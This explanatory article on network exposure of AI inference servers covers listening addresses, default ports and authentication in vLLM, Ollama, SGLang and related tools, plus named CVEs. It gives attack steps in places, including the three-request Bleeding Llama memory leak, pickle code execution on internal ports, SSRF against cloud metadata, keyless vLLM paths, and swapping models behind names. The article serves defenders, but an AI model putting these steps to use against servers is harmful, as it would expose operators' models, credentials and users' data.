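# Network exposure of AI inference servers

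## What decides who can reach an inference server?

An AI inference server is a program that loads a trained model and answers requests sent over a network, such as text from a chatbot's web page or a company's document search. vLLM, SGLang and Ollama are well-known examples, and all three are free to download. Running one used to be a job for laboratories and large firms. According to *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025), easy tools and open models have since brought it to small companies and hobbyists, many of whom set up their servers without much attention to security.

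Many inference servers answer anyone who can connect, without requiring a password or key. This is harmless if only the machine running the server can connect. If the whole internet can connect, a stranger may be able to use the owner's graphics processors (GPUs) for free, copy or delete models, or in bad cases run code on the machine. Which machines can connect depends on ordinary networking facts that have nothing to do with AI.

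### Addresses and ports

An IP address is a number that identifies an interface, which is a machine's attachment to a network. One machine can have several interfaces, such as a wired and a wireless card. In IPv4, the older and still very common version of the Internet Protocol, people write an address as four numbers between 0 and 255, such as 10.0.0.11. Since many programs share a machine, a second number, the port, tells them apart. *ip(7)*, the Linux manual page on IPv4, defines a socket address as an interface address and a 16-bit port number, written like 10.0.0.11:8000. Sixteen bits allow for 65,536 ports.

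Before a program can accept connections it has to pick an address and a port to accept them on. The address is its listening address, and two values matter more than all others:

- 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, always means "this same machine". A laptop that sends something to 127.0.0.1 is talking to itself, so no other machine can use that address to get at a server.
- 0.0.0.0, the wildcard, means every IPv4 interface the machine has, including any the operator has forgotten about.

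An operator can also specify one interface by its address, such as 10.0.0.11. If the operator specifies no address, vLLM's current source code defaults to the wildcard address.

### Private addresses and translation

*Address Allocation for Private Internets* (Rekhter, Moskowitz and colleagues, 1996) sets out three blocks of private IPv4 addresses that any organisation may use internally without asking anyone: those beginning with 10, those from 172.16.0.0 to 172.31.255.255, and those beginning with 192.168. Thousands of companies can use the same private address at once, so it identifies a machine only within a company's own network, and a stranger on the internet cannot send anything directly to 10.0.0.11.

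Private addresses were introduced to save IP addresses, which were running short, rather than to provide security. The memo's security section is a single sentence stating that security is not covered. Rekhter and colleagues also assume that a private machine can communicate with every other machine in the enterprise, so the scheme does not isolate machines within an organisation.

A machine with a private address may still be reachable from the internet, depending on the kind of network address translation (NAT) in use. In NAT, a device along the way rewrites the addresses on passing traffic. According to *Configuration for internet access*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, a NAT device lets machines without public addresses connect out to the internet but prevents internet hosts from starting connections to them. An internet gateway, which connects a customer's cloud network to the internet,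 can let outside connections in. It pairs each public address with one private address and translates between them in both directions, according to AWS's *Enable internet access for a VPC using an internet gateway*. The virtual machine is configured with only the private address, so an operator who logs in and lists its addresses might see only 10.0.0.11, even though anyone in the world may be able to connect to it through its public address. Under IPv6, the newer version of the internet protocol, addresses are globally unique and so public by default.

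### Routes and filters

A route is an entry in a table that tells a machine or router where to send traffic for a given destination. Without one, the machine or router cannot send the traffic on. On AWS, for example, a machine in a part of the network with no route to the internet gateway cannot communicate with the internet, even if it has a public address.

A firewall is a filter, either a separate device or software on the machine itself, that passes or drops traffic according to rules. A security group is the cloud provider's version, a list of rules attached to a virtual machine. Each inbound rule, as AWS describes it, names a source, a range of ports and a protocol. A network segment is a part of a network whose machines can send to one another without passing a filter between them. (The receiving machine may still have a firewall of its own.)

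### The three conditions

A machine can open a connection to a port only if three things hold together:

1. The program listens on an address to which that machine can send, directly or through translation.
2. A route leads from the machine to that address.
3. Every filter on the way permits the traffic.

A port's reachable set consists of the machines for which all three conditions hold. Defenders need only one condition to fail, but this also means that people can rely on a single condition without noticing. For example, the default network that AWS provides comes with an internet gateway and an IPv4 route to it, and gives each new virtual machine a public IPv4 address. A network that the customer builds from scratch comes with none of these. Someone who starts vLLM in the default network without specifying a listening address therefore meets the first two conditions for the entire internet,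 probably without having decided to, and only the filters can still block access.

The set covers only direct connections. An intruder who takes over one member can connect from there, so who the members are matters as well as how many there are.

### A running example

Suppose two GPU machines, A (10.0.0.11) and B (10.0.0.12), serve one model together using vLLM. Applications send requests to the API port on A, which is 8000, the default in vLLM's command reference. The machines also have to communicate with each other, so A has two internal ports that users should never need. vLLM's *Security* lists their defaults as 29500 for coordinating parallel copies of the model and 14579 for transferring the key-value cache, the intermediate results a model keeps about text it has already processed.

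The same pair of machines could stand in three places:

- in a cloud network, behind a security group;
- on a shared segment, next to machines that belong to other teams or other customers;
- on a corporate network, where employees' laptops and desktops have a route to them. Security writers call these machines "endpoints"; here they are staff machines.

Suppose A sits on a shared segment of ordinary size, covering the 256 addresses from 10.0.0.0 to 10.0.0.255. By convention, no machine uses the lowest or highest address, which leaves 254. Suppose all of these are in use and no machine runs a firewall. If vLLM listens on 127.0.0.1, the reachable set of port 8000 contains only A. If vLLM listens on 0.0.0.0, the set grows to 254 machines, A and the 253 others, without any change to routes or filters.

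The same change has very different effects in the other placements:

| Where A stands | Machines that can reach port 8000 if vLLM listens on 127.0.0.1 | If it listens on 0.0.0.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud network, security group admits one application server | 1 | 2 |
| Cloud network with a public address and an internet route, security group admits every source | 1 | the whole internet |
| Shared segment of 254 machines, no firewalls | 1 | 254 |
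| Corporate network: the same segment plus 2,000 staff machines, no filter between | 1 | 2,254 |

Listening on 127.0.0.1 blocks all other machines, including the application server, which is why the loopback column never changes. An inference server is often pointless if no application can use it from another machine, so operators who open the listening address usually have a good reason. Listening on 10.0.0.11 instead of the wildcard would not help if A has only one network interface, because every other machine that can reach the server through the wildcard can reach it at that address too. It makes a difference on a machine with two interfaces, such as one facing the company and one facing only B.

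Each port on a machine has its own reachable set. If the operator puts a filtering program in front of vLLM on A and moves port 8000 back to loopback, the internal ports don't change, because they have their own listening addresses. Both default to 127.0.0.1, but with two machines the operator has to enter an address that B can use. Even that address may do little to limit who can connect. vLLM relies for much of its internal communication on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library whose coordination service (TCPStore) listens on all interfaces by default. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, records a case in which it did so whatever address the operator had given vLLM. Port 8000 may therefore be reachable from only one machine while port 29500 is still reachable from 254. vLLM's developers add that the server uses PyTorch even on a single machine,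 so an operator with just one GPU machine can have this problem too. Another of vLLM's multi-machine modes uses port 29501 by default, which a firewall rule that blocks only 29500 would miss.

### Reachable, authenticated, vulnerable

People often conflate three things when they call a server "exposed". Reachability is who can connect to it. Authentication determines whom it then serves, by checking a password, a key or a certificate. Vulnerability is what someone can do through an open connection.

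The lack of a password on port 29500 is tolerable if only A and B can connect to it. A port that does check a key may still be exposed, because the check may not cover everything behind it. vLLM requires a key only if the operator sets one, and even then the key protects only some of the addresses within its HTTP interface (API paths, such as /v1/models), while others on the same port answer without it. Some of the worst things a connection can do are also part of how the software normally works. PyTorch's *Security Policy* warns that if someone runs a program with its distributed features, "anybody with access to the network can execute arbitrary code" with that user's privileges. The policy also states that PyTorch's developers do not consider this a vulnerability, so no patch is planned and the operator is responsible for keeping strangers from connecting.

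### Why so many servers do not ask who is calling

The missing passwords make more sense given that some of these programs began as tools for one person on one computer. According to Ollama's documentation, its local API is at localhost, another name for loopback, on port 11434 and requires no authentication. That is reasonable on a laptop, because only programs on the same computer can reach the loopback address. It stops being reasonable when somebody changes the listening address so that a colleague can use the model too, because the server then has neither loopback nor a password to limit access.

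Other software was built for clusters, groups of machines that one team runs as a unit. PyTorch's developers left authorization out of its distributed features for speed and meant them only for internal communication. Ray, a framework for spreading work over many machines, which vLLM can use, was also built for clusters. Ray's *Security* states that isolation "must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster" and that Ray is meant to run on a safe network. Until late 2025, Ray had no built-in authentication between a user's browser and its dashboard, as Saglam (2025) acknowledged in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, written for the company Anyscale, whose own services already had such protection. Version 2.52.0 of Ray added an optional check based on a secret token, and Ray's *Token Authentication* lists "disabled" as the default.

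TorchServe, a model server from the PyTorch project, requires a token by default, according to PyTorch's *Security Policy* for that program, but the project no longer maintains it. Other servers leave authentication off, which is defensible if the network is closed, but the program cannot check whether it is. vLLM, for example, starts the same way on a sealed two-machine network as on a rented machine with a public address.

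## What can a stranger do through the API port?

If an API port requires no key, a stranger can run the model for free. What else they can do depends on the program. vLLM mostly answers requests for a model the operator chose at startup, while Ollama manages a collection of models through the same port it uses for chat. Flaws in either program can let a stranger do things its developers never intended.

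### Default settings

Many operators never change a program's default settings. The table below lists the defaults for five common inference servers. These include llama.cpp, a compact program that can run models on ordinary computers without a GPU, and Triton, NVIDIA's server for many kinds of models. The rows for SGLang, llama.cpp and Triton describe versions from 2025, and later versions may differ.

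| Server | Default listening address | Default API port | Checks who is calling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 127.0.0.1 | 11434 | No, and has no setting for it |
| vLLM | 0.0.0.0 | 8000 | Only if the operator sets a key |
| SGLang | 127.0.0.1 | 30000 | Only if the operator sets a key |
| llama.cpp | 127.0.0.1 | 8080 | Only if the operator sets a key |
| Triton | 0.0.0.0 | 8000 for HTTP, 8001 for gRPC (a protocol through which programs call each other's functions) | Not by default |

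vLLM and Triton start on the wildcard, probably because operators mostly run them in data centres, with the application on another machine. The other three lose the protection of loopback once a second machine needs the model. SGLang and llama.cpp can at least require a key at that point, but Ollama's operator has to find protection elsewhere.

### Does Ollama listen on every interface?

An ordinary Ollama installation listens only on 127.0.0.1, so a stranger on another machine can't reach its API. Ollama's documentation gives this default, as does Elastic's *Ollama API Accessed from External Network*, which describes a rule for detecting outside connections to Ollama. A security guide from Local AI Master contradicts this by describing what an attacker "on your subnet" can do with default Ollama, such as listing its models. That would only work if Ollama listened beyond loopback.

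The confusion probably comes from Ollama's container image. A container packages a program with the files it needs, and usually has its own network interface and loopback address. Ollama's instructions for Docker, a popular container program, publish port 11434, which means that Docker forwards connections from that port on the host machine to the container. These connections come from outside the container, so a server listening only on the container's loopback address would never receive them. The server in the image therefore has to listen beyond the loopback address for the official command to work.

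Google Cloud's *Run LLM inference on GPUs with Gemma 4 and Ollama* fits this explanation. Its instructions explicitly set the same image to listen on 0.0.0.0 and rely on the cloud platform to reject unauthenticated callers. Someone who first used Ollama as a container might well conclude that it listens on all network interfaces by default.

Ordinary installations don't always stay on loopback either. Operators configure Ollama through environment variables, named settings that the operating system passes to a program. Ollama's instructions for setting them on Mac and Linux use the listening address as the example and set it to 0.0.0.0. The documentation also explains how to share a server through ngrok or Cloudflare Tunnel, services that carry outside traffic to a program on the user's machine. The tunnel program runs on the same machine as Ollama and forwards outside requests to it, so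 Ollama keeps listening on 127.0.0.1 and an operator who checked only the listening address would see nothing unusual.

### What an open Ollama port allows

Ollama's HTTP interface allows most of what the owner can do at the keyboard. A guide from the website Serverman lists API paths for generating text and for listing, downloading and deleting models. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the paths for creating and uploading models also have no authentication.

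| Operation | API path | What a stranger could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| List models | /api/tags | Find out what the server has |
| Run a model | /api/generate, /api/chat | Use the owner's hardware for free |
| Download a model | /api/pull | Fill the disk, or bring in a model of their choosing |
| Create a model | /api/create | Make a variant with different standing instructions |
| Copy a model | /api/copy | Store a model under another name |
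| Delete a model | /api/delete | Break the applications that use it |
| Upload a model | /api/push | Send a model to a registry, an online store of models |

A stranger can list a server's models to find out whether it is worth using. Lenhard (2026) reports in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* that roughly three quarters of all requests to decoy servers imitating Ollama and other programs were of this kind. Uploading models to a registry matters most to owners who have trained a model on their own data, since a thief may want only the copy in the registry. Elastic lists model theft among the risks of an exposed Ollama server.

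A stranger can also tamper with a model in a way that lasts after they disconnect. Applications request models from Ollama by name, so if somebody replaces the model behind a name, the applications will use the substitute without any change to their own code or settings. In August 2026, researchers demonstrated such lasting "model poisoning" through Ollama, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026). They reached Ollama through a since-patched flaw in NemoClaw, NVIDIA software for running AI agents.

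The researchers used a technique called DNS rebinding, in which a malicious website changes the IP address that its domain name points to, so that a visitor's browser sends the site's requests to the visitor's own computer or another machine on their network. An attacker who can't reach the port directly can therefore reach it through the browser of someone who can. Ollama has a setting that controls which websites' scripts may use it, and by default it accepts only scripts from the local machine. This setting doesn't replace a password, because it relies on browsers to respect it and a stranger can ignore it by connecting with any other program.

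A stranger can disrupt the owner's use of the server with ordinary requests. By default, Ollama processes one request per model at a time and queues up to 512 before it rejects new ones, so if a stranger keeps the queue full, it rejects the owner's requests too. A request can also set how long the model stays in memory afterwards, from not at all to indefinitely, overriding the operator's setting.

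**The owner's cloud account.** Ollama's developers also host models on their own servers. According to Ollama's *Authentication*, users need an account to run these cloud models, publish models or download private ones. A program that contacts ollama.com directly must present a key. But once the owner has signed in on a machine, the local server authenticates cloud requests automatically. Ollama's documentation says this also works through the local API. Because the local API requires no key, a stranger who can connect to port 11434 could probably run cloud models on the owner's account, and perhaps download the owner's private models too, though this is an inference from how the two parts work together. Owners who don't need the cloud features can turn them off with the environment variable OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD.

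### Why vLLM's key does not close its port

Setting an API key for vLLM on machine A doesn't change which machines can connect to port 8000, and the key covers fewer requests than the operator might expect.

When a request comes in, vLLM compares the beginning of the API path with four prefixes: /v1, /v2, /inference and /cohere. If the path starts with one of these, the caller has to present the key. If it doesn't, vLLM answers without checking. vLLM's documentation lists many paths that fall outside the prefixes, including these:

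| Effect | API paths that need no key |
|---|---|
| Run the model | /invocations, /generative_scoring, /pooling, /classify, /score, /rerank |
| Interrupt the service | /pause, /abort_requests, /scale_elastic_ep |
| Change the model | /update_weights |
| Reveal information about the server | /version, /load |

The most serious gap is probably /invocations, which vLLM offers for compatibility with SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service. It runs the same inference functions as the paths that require a key, so a stranger without a key can use the model about as well as a customer with one. vLLM also leaves a few protected functions open under a second name. For example, /v1/score requires a key, but the same function is available without one at /score.

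The control paths let a stranger do damage without running the model. A request to /pause stops text generation for every user, and a request to /abort_requests discards work in progress. The /update_weights path is for reinforcement learning, in which a training program keeps sending the server new versions of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). vLLM's developers warn that calls to this path can change how the model behaves. The control paths exist only on servers that generate text, which include most chat deployments.

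Operators can add to the open paths, sometimes by accident. A development mode adds /collective_rpc, which lets callers run arbitrary functions of the inference engine, and vLLM's developers say never to turn this mode on in production. Plugins can add paths too, and these are open unless they begin with one of the four prefixes or the plugin has its own authentication. The list of open paths also changes between versions, so an operator needs the one for the installed version. An earlier edition of vLLM's documentation listed /inference/v1/generate as open, but the current edition lists it as guarded.

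In *Self-Hosted LLM for Sensitive Data*, Chaudary (2026) tested the API key check of vLLM 0.33.0 on 9 November 2026. With a key set, the server rejected a request to /v1/chat/completions that lacked the key (HTTP 401, unauthorized) and accepted the same request with the key (HTTP 200, success). It also accepted requests without the key to /invocations and to /metrics, which provides statistics about the model and its load.

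Chaudary's test machine had no GPU, so instead of a complete server, Chaudary ran vLLM's unmodified key-checking code in front of stand-in functions that return a fixed text. The second 200 shows that the check let the request through, but no model answered it. This hardly weakens the result, because the source code of the same version connects /invocations to the real inference functions, and vLLM's developers document the behaviour. They do not treat it as a bug. They advise, "Do not rely exclusively on --api-key for securing access to vLLM", and recommend a reverse proxy, a server placed in front of vLLM that passes on only chosen paths. Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication* likewise describes the key as basic protection and suggests also encrypting the connection. Over plain HTTP, anyone who can observe the traffic can read the key and use it.

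In vLLM versions from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0, which contains the fix, attackers without the key could also get past the check on the guarded paths. The security company X41 D-Sec found this flaw while auditing vLLM's source code, and it is listed as CVE-2026-48746 in the public catalogue of software flaws. According to Corgea's *vLLM*, the check took the requested path from a web address that another library had reconstructed, partly from a header that the caller controls. Chaudary reports that a caller could manipulate this header so that the path being checked differed from the one vLLM served.

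vLLM can also open a second port, for gRPC, if the operator asks for one. It uses the same listening address as the HTTP port, and has neither authentication nor encryption. A caller can run the model through it, pause the engine and in some set-ups shut it down. vLLM's developers intend it for programs that run close together on a trusted network. If vLLM listens on the wildcard, though, the gRPC port does too, and a key on port 8000 has no effect on it.

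### Misusing ordinary requests

A stranger who can run the model may also be able to make the server fetch data from other machines. Some models accept images, and a request may contain an image's web address instead of the image itself, in which case vLLM fetches it. The caller can enter an address that vLLM can reach but the caller can't, such as another server on the company's internal network or 169.254.169.254, where machines in many clouds look up information about themselves, sometimes including credentials. This is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). The operator can limit it by listing the domains from which vLLM may fetch media, and can also stop vLLM from following redirects, which could otherwise lead from a listed domain to an unlisted one.

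Callers can also use up the machine's resources. By default, a single request to vLLM can generate up to 16,384 separate answers. vLLM's developers suggest a limit of something like 64 or 128 for public servers. Callers may also send data in a compressed form, and a few hundred bytes could expand to hundreds of gigabytes in memory. vLLM now checks the data's stated size before expanding it and by default refuses anything over 2 gigabytes.

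### When the software has a flaw

Most of the actions above use the software as designed, and an operator could in principle learn about them from the documentation. But the software may also have undiscovered flaws, and the operator can't know what those allow through an open port until somebody finds them.

CVE-2026-7482, nicknamed Bleeding Llama, is a flaw in Ollama that the security company Cyera disclosed on 5 May 2026. It lets a stranger read parts of the server's memory, and it has a severity score of 9.1 out of 10. As NewMaxx describes it, the attack takes three requests:

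1. The attacker uploads a model file in GGUF, a common format for models. The file claims to contain more data than it does.
2. The attacker asks Ollama to create a model from it, which involves converting the data to a more compact form. Ollama trusts the stated size, reads past the end of the data into neighbouring memory, and writes what it finds there into the new model.
3. The attacker asks Ollama to upload the new model to a registry that the attacker controls.

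The neighbouring memory may contain other users' conversations, system prompts (an application's standing instructions to the model) and environment variables. People often store passwords and keys for other services in environment variables, so the theft can give an attacker access to those services too. If a coding agent uses Ollama, the contents of files it has read can also end up in this memory.

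All three steps use API paths that Ollama deliberately leaves open to requests without a key. Anyone can therefore exploit the flaw from a machine that can reach the port, and NewMaxx stresses that this includes machines on a company's internal network. Requiring a key would limit the attack to people who have one. Even a server on loopback is not entirely safe, because other programs on the same computer can send it requests.

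Ollama's developers had fixed the flaw on 25 February, in version 0.17.1, about ten weeks before Cyera's disclosure. The release notes did not mention that the update concerned security, so many operators had no particular reason to install it. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026), a warning from Thailand's national computer emergency team, gives the same account of the attack and the fix, but it isn't independent confirmation because it also relies on Cyera's research. As of 10 May, Cyera had not published a working attack program, and nobody had confirmed an attack on a specific victim. The lack of confirmed attacks is weak evidence that none took place, because the attack doesn't crash the server or leave errors in its logs. NewMaxx therefore advises operators whose older servers were reachable to replace any passwords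 and keys the server had in its environment. The update leaves the paths for creating and uploading models open, so the next flaw in the same part of Ollama could be just as easy to exploit.

An older flaw in Ollama, CVE-2024-37032, had worse consequences. The security company Wiz disclosed it in June 2024 as Probllama. When downloading a model, Ollama versions before 0.1.34 did not properly check an identifier from the registry, so a malicious registry could make Ollama write files outside its model folder. If the port was open, a stranger could start such a download through /api/pull, and Wiz showed that the attacker could then run code on the machine. Container installations were especially at risk because Ollama ran in them with administrator rights.

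New flaws continue to appear in other servers too. In September 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) relayed a warning about vulnerabilities in Triton versions up to 26.06.

### Monitoring programs on the same machine

A machine that runs an inference server usually runs other programs too, and these may also have open ports. NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter reads the temperature, memory use, workload and errors of a machine's GPUs and publishes them over HTTP, typically on port 9400, so that a monitoring system can collect them. It also publishes each GPU's exact model and unique identifier. The security company Lava found that every exporter it could reach from the internet gave this information to anyone who requested it (Markovic, 2026, *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*). A stranger can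 use it to learn what GPUs a company has and how busy they are.

Lava also found a flaw in the exporter, CVE-2026-47483, with a severity score of 8.2. About a quarter of the exposed machines offered a second set of API paths under /debug/pprof, which developers use to study a program's performance. The caller decides how long some of these requests stay open, and each one takes up memory. A stranger who sends enough of them at once can crash the exporter, and the operator can then no longer monitor the GPUs. Lava's researchers found the same paths open when they ran NVIDIA's official container with its default settings.

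The crash may also affect the inference server. According to *Lava flags NVIDIA DCGM flaw exposing AI GPU servers* (Lagonsin, 2026), the attack strains the processor and memory that AI workloads on the same machine need. Lava crashed the exporter only in a controlled environment, so how badly the attack would affect a real inference server is less certain. The official description of 28 July 2026, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), also mentions possible disclosure of information. News of Lava's research followed in October.

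NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 4.8.2. According to the release notes, *NVIDIA/dcgm-exporter 4.5.3-4.8.2*, the debugging paths are now off unless the operator turns them on. Lava still recommends letting only an organisation's own monitoring systems connect to the exporter. On machine A, an operator who has restricted port 8000 would have to restrict port 9400 too.

Operators with AMD hardware have a similar problem. AMD confirmed that its Device Metrics Exporter opened port 50061 on every network interface by default, and that strangers could use the service behind it without authentication. The exporter also opened port 6601 on every interface.

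## Why are the ports between cluster machines more dangerous?

A stranger who connects to an API port can usually do only what its developers built it for, such as running or deleting a model. An internal port often allows much more. Developers wrote the programs behind these ports to handle messages from other parts of the same deployment, and some of these programs run any code a message contains. A stranger who can reach such a port may be able to take over the whole machine, including its models, users' conversations and any passwords on it.

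### Why operators split a model

Large models need more memory than one GPU has. *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026), from LMSYS, the non-profit organisation that hosts SGLang, describes a trillion-parameter model that takes up 120 GB on each of eight GPUs, or 960 GB in total. The model would fill twelve 80 GB GPUs and leave no room for the key-value cache, so an operator with eight GPUs per machine would need two machines.

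Operators can divide the work in several ways:

- Tensor parallelism splits the calculations within each layer of the model, so the GPUs have to exchange partial results many times for every word.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each machine a different group of layers, and each machine passes its results to the next.
- Expert parallelism suits models that consist of many sub-networks ("experts"), only a few of which process any given word. The experts sit on different GPUs.
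- Data parallelism runs several copies of the model and shares the requests among them.

An operator can also have one machine read prompts and another write the answers, in which case the first has to send its key-value cache to the second. All of this requires connections between machines, and each kind of connection can open ports:

| Channel | What it is for | Example of a program that uses it |
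|---|---|---|
| torch.distributed | Coordinating PyTorch processes and exchanging numbers between them | vLLM, SGLang |
| ZeroMQ, a messaging library | Short control messages, such as which requests to process next | vLLM, SGLang |
| Key-value cache transfer | Moving the cache from one machine to another | vLLM |
| gRPC | Calling functions in a program on another machine | Ray |

Processes in torch.distributed need the TCPStore to find each other when they start. It is a small table on one machine where they leave information such as their addresses. Large amounts of data then move between GPUs through other software, such as NVIDIA's NCCL library.

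vLLM's developers describe all communication between the machines of a deployment as "insecure by default". According to PyTorch's *SECURITY.md*, TCPStore and the rest of the distributed package also send their messages unencrypted.

Even a stranger who can reach only the API port can sometimes exploit internal channels. On 30 July 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported that two of SGLang's API paths let anyone start a transfer of the model's weights through NCCL if the operator hasn't set an API key. A stranger can steal the complete model this way.

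### How unpacking a message can run code

Most of the serious flaws in internal ports involve pickle, a format in Python's standard library for turning objects into bytes and back. One machine can pickle an object and send the bytes to another, which rebuilds the object. Developers like pickle because they can send almost any Python object without first defining a message format.

A format such as JSON contains only data: text, numbers, lists and so on. A pickle also contains instructions for rebuilding the object. Orca Security, a cloud security company, explains that these instructions name a function and the arguments to call it with. Normally this is a function that creates the object, but pickle doesn't check. The sender can name any function that Python can find, including ones that run operating-system commands. An attack therefore goes like this:

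1. A stranger connects to an internal port that requires no password.
2. The stranger sends a pickle that names a function of their choosing.
3. The server unpacks the pickle to find out what the message is.
4. During unpacking, Python calls the function with the server program's privileges.
5. The server may now notice that the result isn't a valid message, but the function has already run.

Checking a message after unpacking it is therefore too late. Orca found error handling in SGLang that would catch a bad message, but only after step 4.

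Developers can replace pickle with a format that contains only data, such as JSON or msgpack (which is more compact). Or they can keep pickle and add an HMAC, a short code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver computes the code again with the same key, and if the two don't match, it discards the message without unpacking it. This stops attackers who don't have the key, but anyone who steals it can still run code.

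### A private address that did not keep the port private

vLLM's developers tell operators to keep internal ports on a private network. With CVE-2025-47277, an operator could try to do this and still expose a port to strangers. The flaw affected vLLM versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 if they used PyNcclPipe, one of vLLM's methods for transferring the key-value cache.

Suppose machine A has two network interfaces. One has the address 10.0.0.11, on the shared segment of 254 machines. The other has the address 192.168.50.1 and connects only to B. The operator sets vLLM's `--kv-ip` option to 192.168.50.1, expecting that only A and B can reach the cache-transfer port. OSV's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via PyNcclPipe Communication Service* (2026) contains the developers' account of what happened instead:

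1. vLLM gave the private address to PyTorch's TCPStore.
2. TCPStore used it only as the address for clients to connect to.
3. For incoming connections, TCPStore listened on every interface, including 10.0.0.11.
4. vLLM unpacked the control messages that arrived there with pickle.

Any of the 254 machines on the segment could therefore reach the port and run code on A. The operator had little reason to suspect this, because A and B would still have communicated normally.

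Three parties found the flaw independently. PyTorch's developers replied that TCPStore's behaviour was intentional. vLLM's developers then worked around it in version 0.8.5 by forcing TCPStore to listen only on the interface the operator specifies.

Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025) lists four conditions for being affected: the operator had to use vLLM's old V0 engine, use PyNcclPipe, connect the machine to a second network besides the isolated one, and rely on `--kv-ip` to keep that second network out. The V0 engine stopped being the default in version 0.8.0, so this setup was probably never common. Red Hat adds that its own products run vLLM in containers with a single network interface, where choosing an address can't restrict access.

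Another vLLM socket had a similar problem with milder effects. According to OSV's *Data exposure via ZeroMQ on multi-node vLLM deployment* (2026), the main machine of every multi-machine deployment opened a ZeroMQ socket on all interfaces, even if the deployment never used it. Anyone who connected received copies of internal messages, which vLLM's developers consider useless to an attacker. But they could also slow down or block the server by connecting many times without reading the messages. The socket's port number was random, so operators couldn't write a firewall rule for it in advance and had to block everything except known ports. Version 0.8.5 fixed this too.

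### The SGLang flaws of 2026

Between March and mid-July 2026, researchers disclosed five flaws that let strangers run code over the network on machines with SGLang. All five depend on features that are off by default. On 30 July, CERT/CC reported more such flaws, including one that a stranger can exploit without a key through an API path.

Orca found the two vulnerabilities from March. SGLang's server for generating images and videos starts a ZeroMQ "broker" alongside the API to pass on jobs. The broker listens on every interface and unpickles every message it receives (CVE-2026-3059). Its port number is one higher than the API's, so 30001 by default. SGLang had a setting for the broker's address, but the code ignored it. If machine A ran this server with its API on loopback, only A could reach port 30000, but all 254 machines on the segment could reach port 30001. Orca found the same combination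 of an exposed port and unpickling in a component that lets a separate machine process images before the language model uses them (CVE-2026-3060).

Antiproof, a group of security researchers, found the two vulnerabilities from May. One, CVE-2026-7301, is in the scheduler of the image and video server. The other, CVE-2026-7304, is reached through the API port rather than an internal one. It involves custom logit processors, small pieces of code that adjust the model's scores for possible next words. If the operator has allowed them, a request can include one in a format related to pickle. SGLang's documentation recommends turning this option on for the models DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4, so some operators will have done so without thinking of it as a risk.

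CVE-2026-14890, disclosed on 16 July, is in a backup system for expert parallelism. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) describes an unauthenticated ZeroMQ socket that listens on an address other machines can reach.

| Flaw | Feature that must be on | Where the server listens | Severity (out of 10) | Patch status |
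|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-3059 | Image and video generation | Every interface | 9.8 | CERT/CC lists 0.5.10 as fixed, but this is doubtful |
| CVE-2026-3060 | Separate image encoding over ZeroMQ | Every interface | 9.8 | Same as above |
| CVE-2026-7301 | Image and video generation | Same address as the API | 9.8 | No confirmed fix |
| CVE-2026-7304 | Custom logit processors | The API port itself | 9.8 | No confirmed fix |
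| CVE-2026-14890 | Expert-parallel backup | An address other machines can reach | 9.1 | Sources disagree |

CERT/CC states that SGLang 0.5.10 addresses the March flaws, but the code change linked in its notice fixed only a third, less serious flaw, in a script for replaying crash data. The change, *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989* (zwang86, 2026), originally covered all three flaws by adding a filter that restricts which functions a pickle may call. A reviewer objected that attackers could get around any such filter, and zwang86 removed it from the two network components, planning to replace pickle there later.

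SGLang's developers merged this change on 27 March and released version 0.5.10 on 5 April. That release could include a proper fix for the two network flaws only if one was added in those nine days, which is possible, but operators shouldn't assume it. The reviewer was right about the filter, since CERT/CC reported in July that attackers could bypass it through one of SGLang's API paths.

For CVE-2026-7301, GCVE's *GHSA-gwv6-pq6m-p3rq* (2026) lists SGLang versions 0.5.5 to 0.5.12 as affected. Version 0.5.13 may also be affected, because 0.5.12 was the newest version when CERT/CC published the flaw. For CVE-2026-14890, MITRE's *CVE-2026-14890* lists versions up to 0.5.14. CERT/CC knew of no patch on 16 July, but the software company Action1 reports in *CVE-2026-14890* that one is available. Action1 may be right, since SGLang has had nine numbered releases after 0.5.14, the latest being 0.5.23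 on 30 October (SGLang, 2026).

CERT/CC also recommends that operators set SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC to "false" to stop SGLang from using pickle between processes. In July the default was still "true", although SGLang's developers had begun moving to msgpack.

### The default address of CVE-2026-7301

Sources disagree about whether the scheduler's socket is open to other machines by default. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) gives the socket's default listening address as 0.0.0.0. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, gives the same address in *CVE-2026-7301 Detail* (2026), but CERT/CC supplied that entry, so it isn't independent confirmation. Antiproof, which found the flaw in the source code, gives the default as 127.0.0.1.

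Antiproof is almost certainly right about the code and also explains the confusion. SGLang's official installation guide sets the address to 0.0.0.0 in every example of starting a server. The official configuration for Docker Compose, a tool for starting containers, also lets the container use the host machine's network interfaces directly. The server uses loopback by default, but anyone who copies the official instructions gets the wildcard address.

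The scheduler takes its listening address from the same setting as the API, so an operator who opens the API to an application on another machine also opens the scheduler's port. Only a firewall can then block access to the scheduler while leaving the API reachable. The broker in CVE-2026-3059 is worse because it listens on every interface whatever the operator sets.

### Copied code

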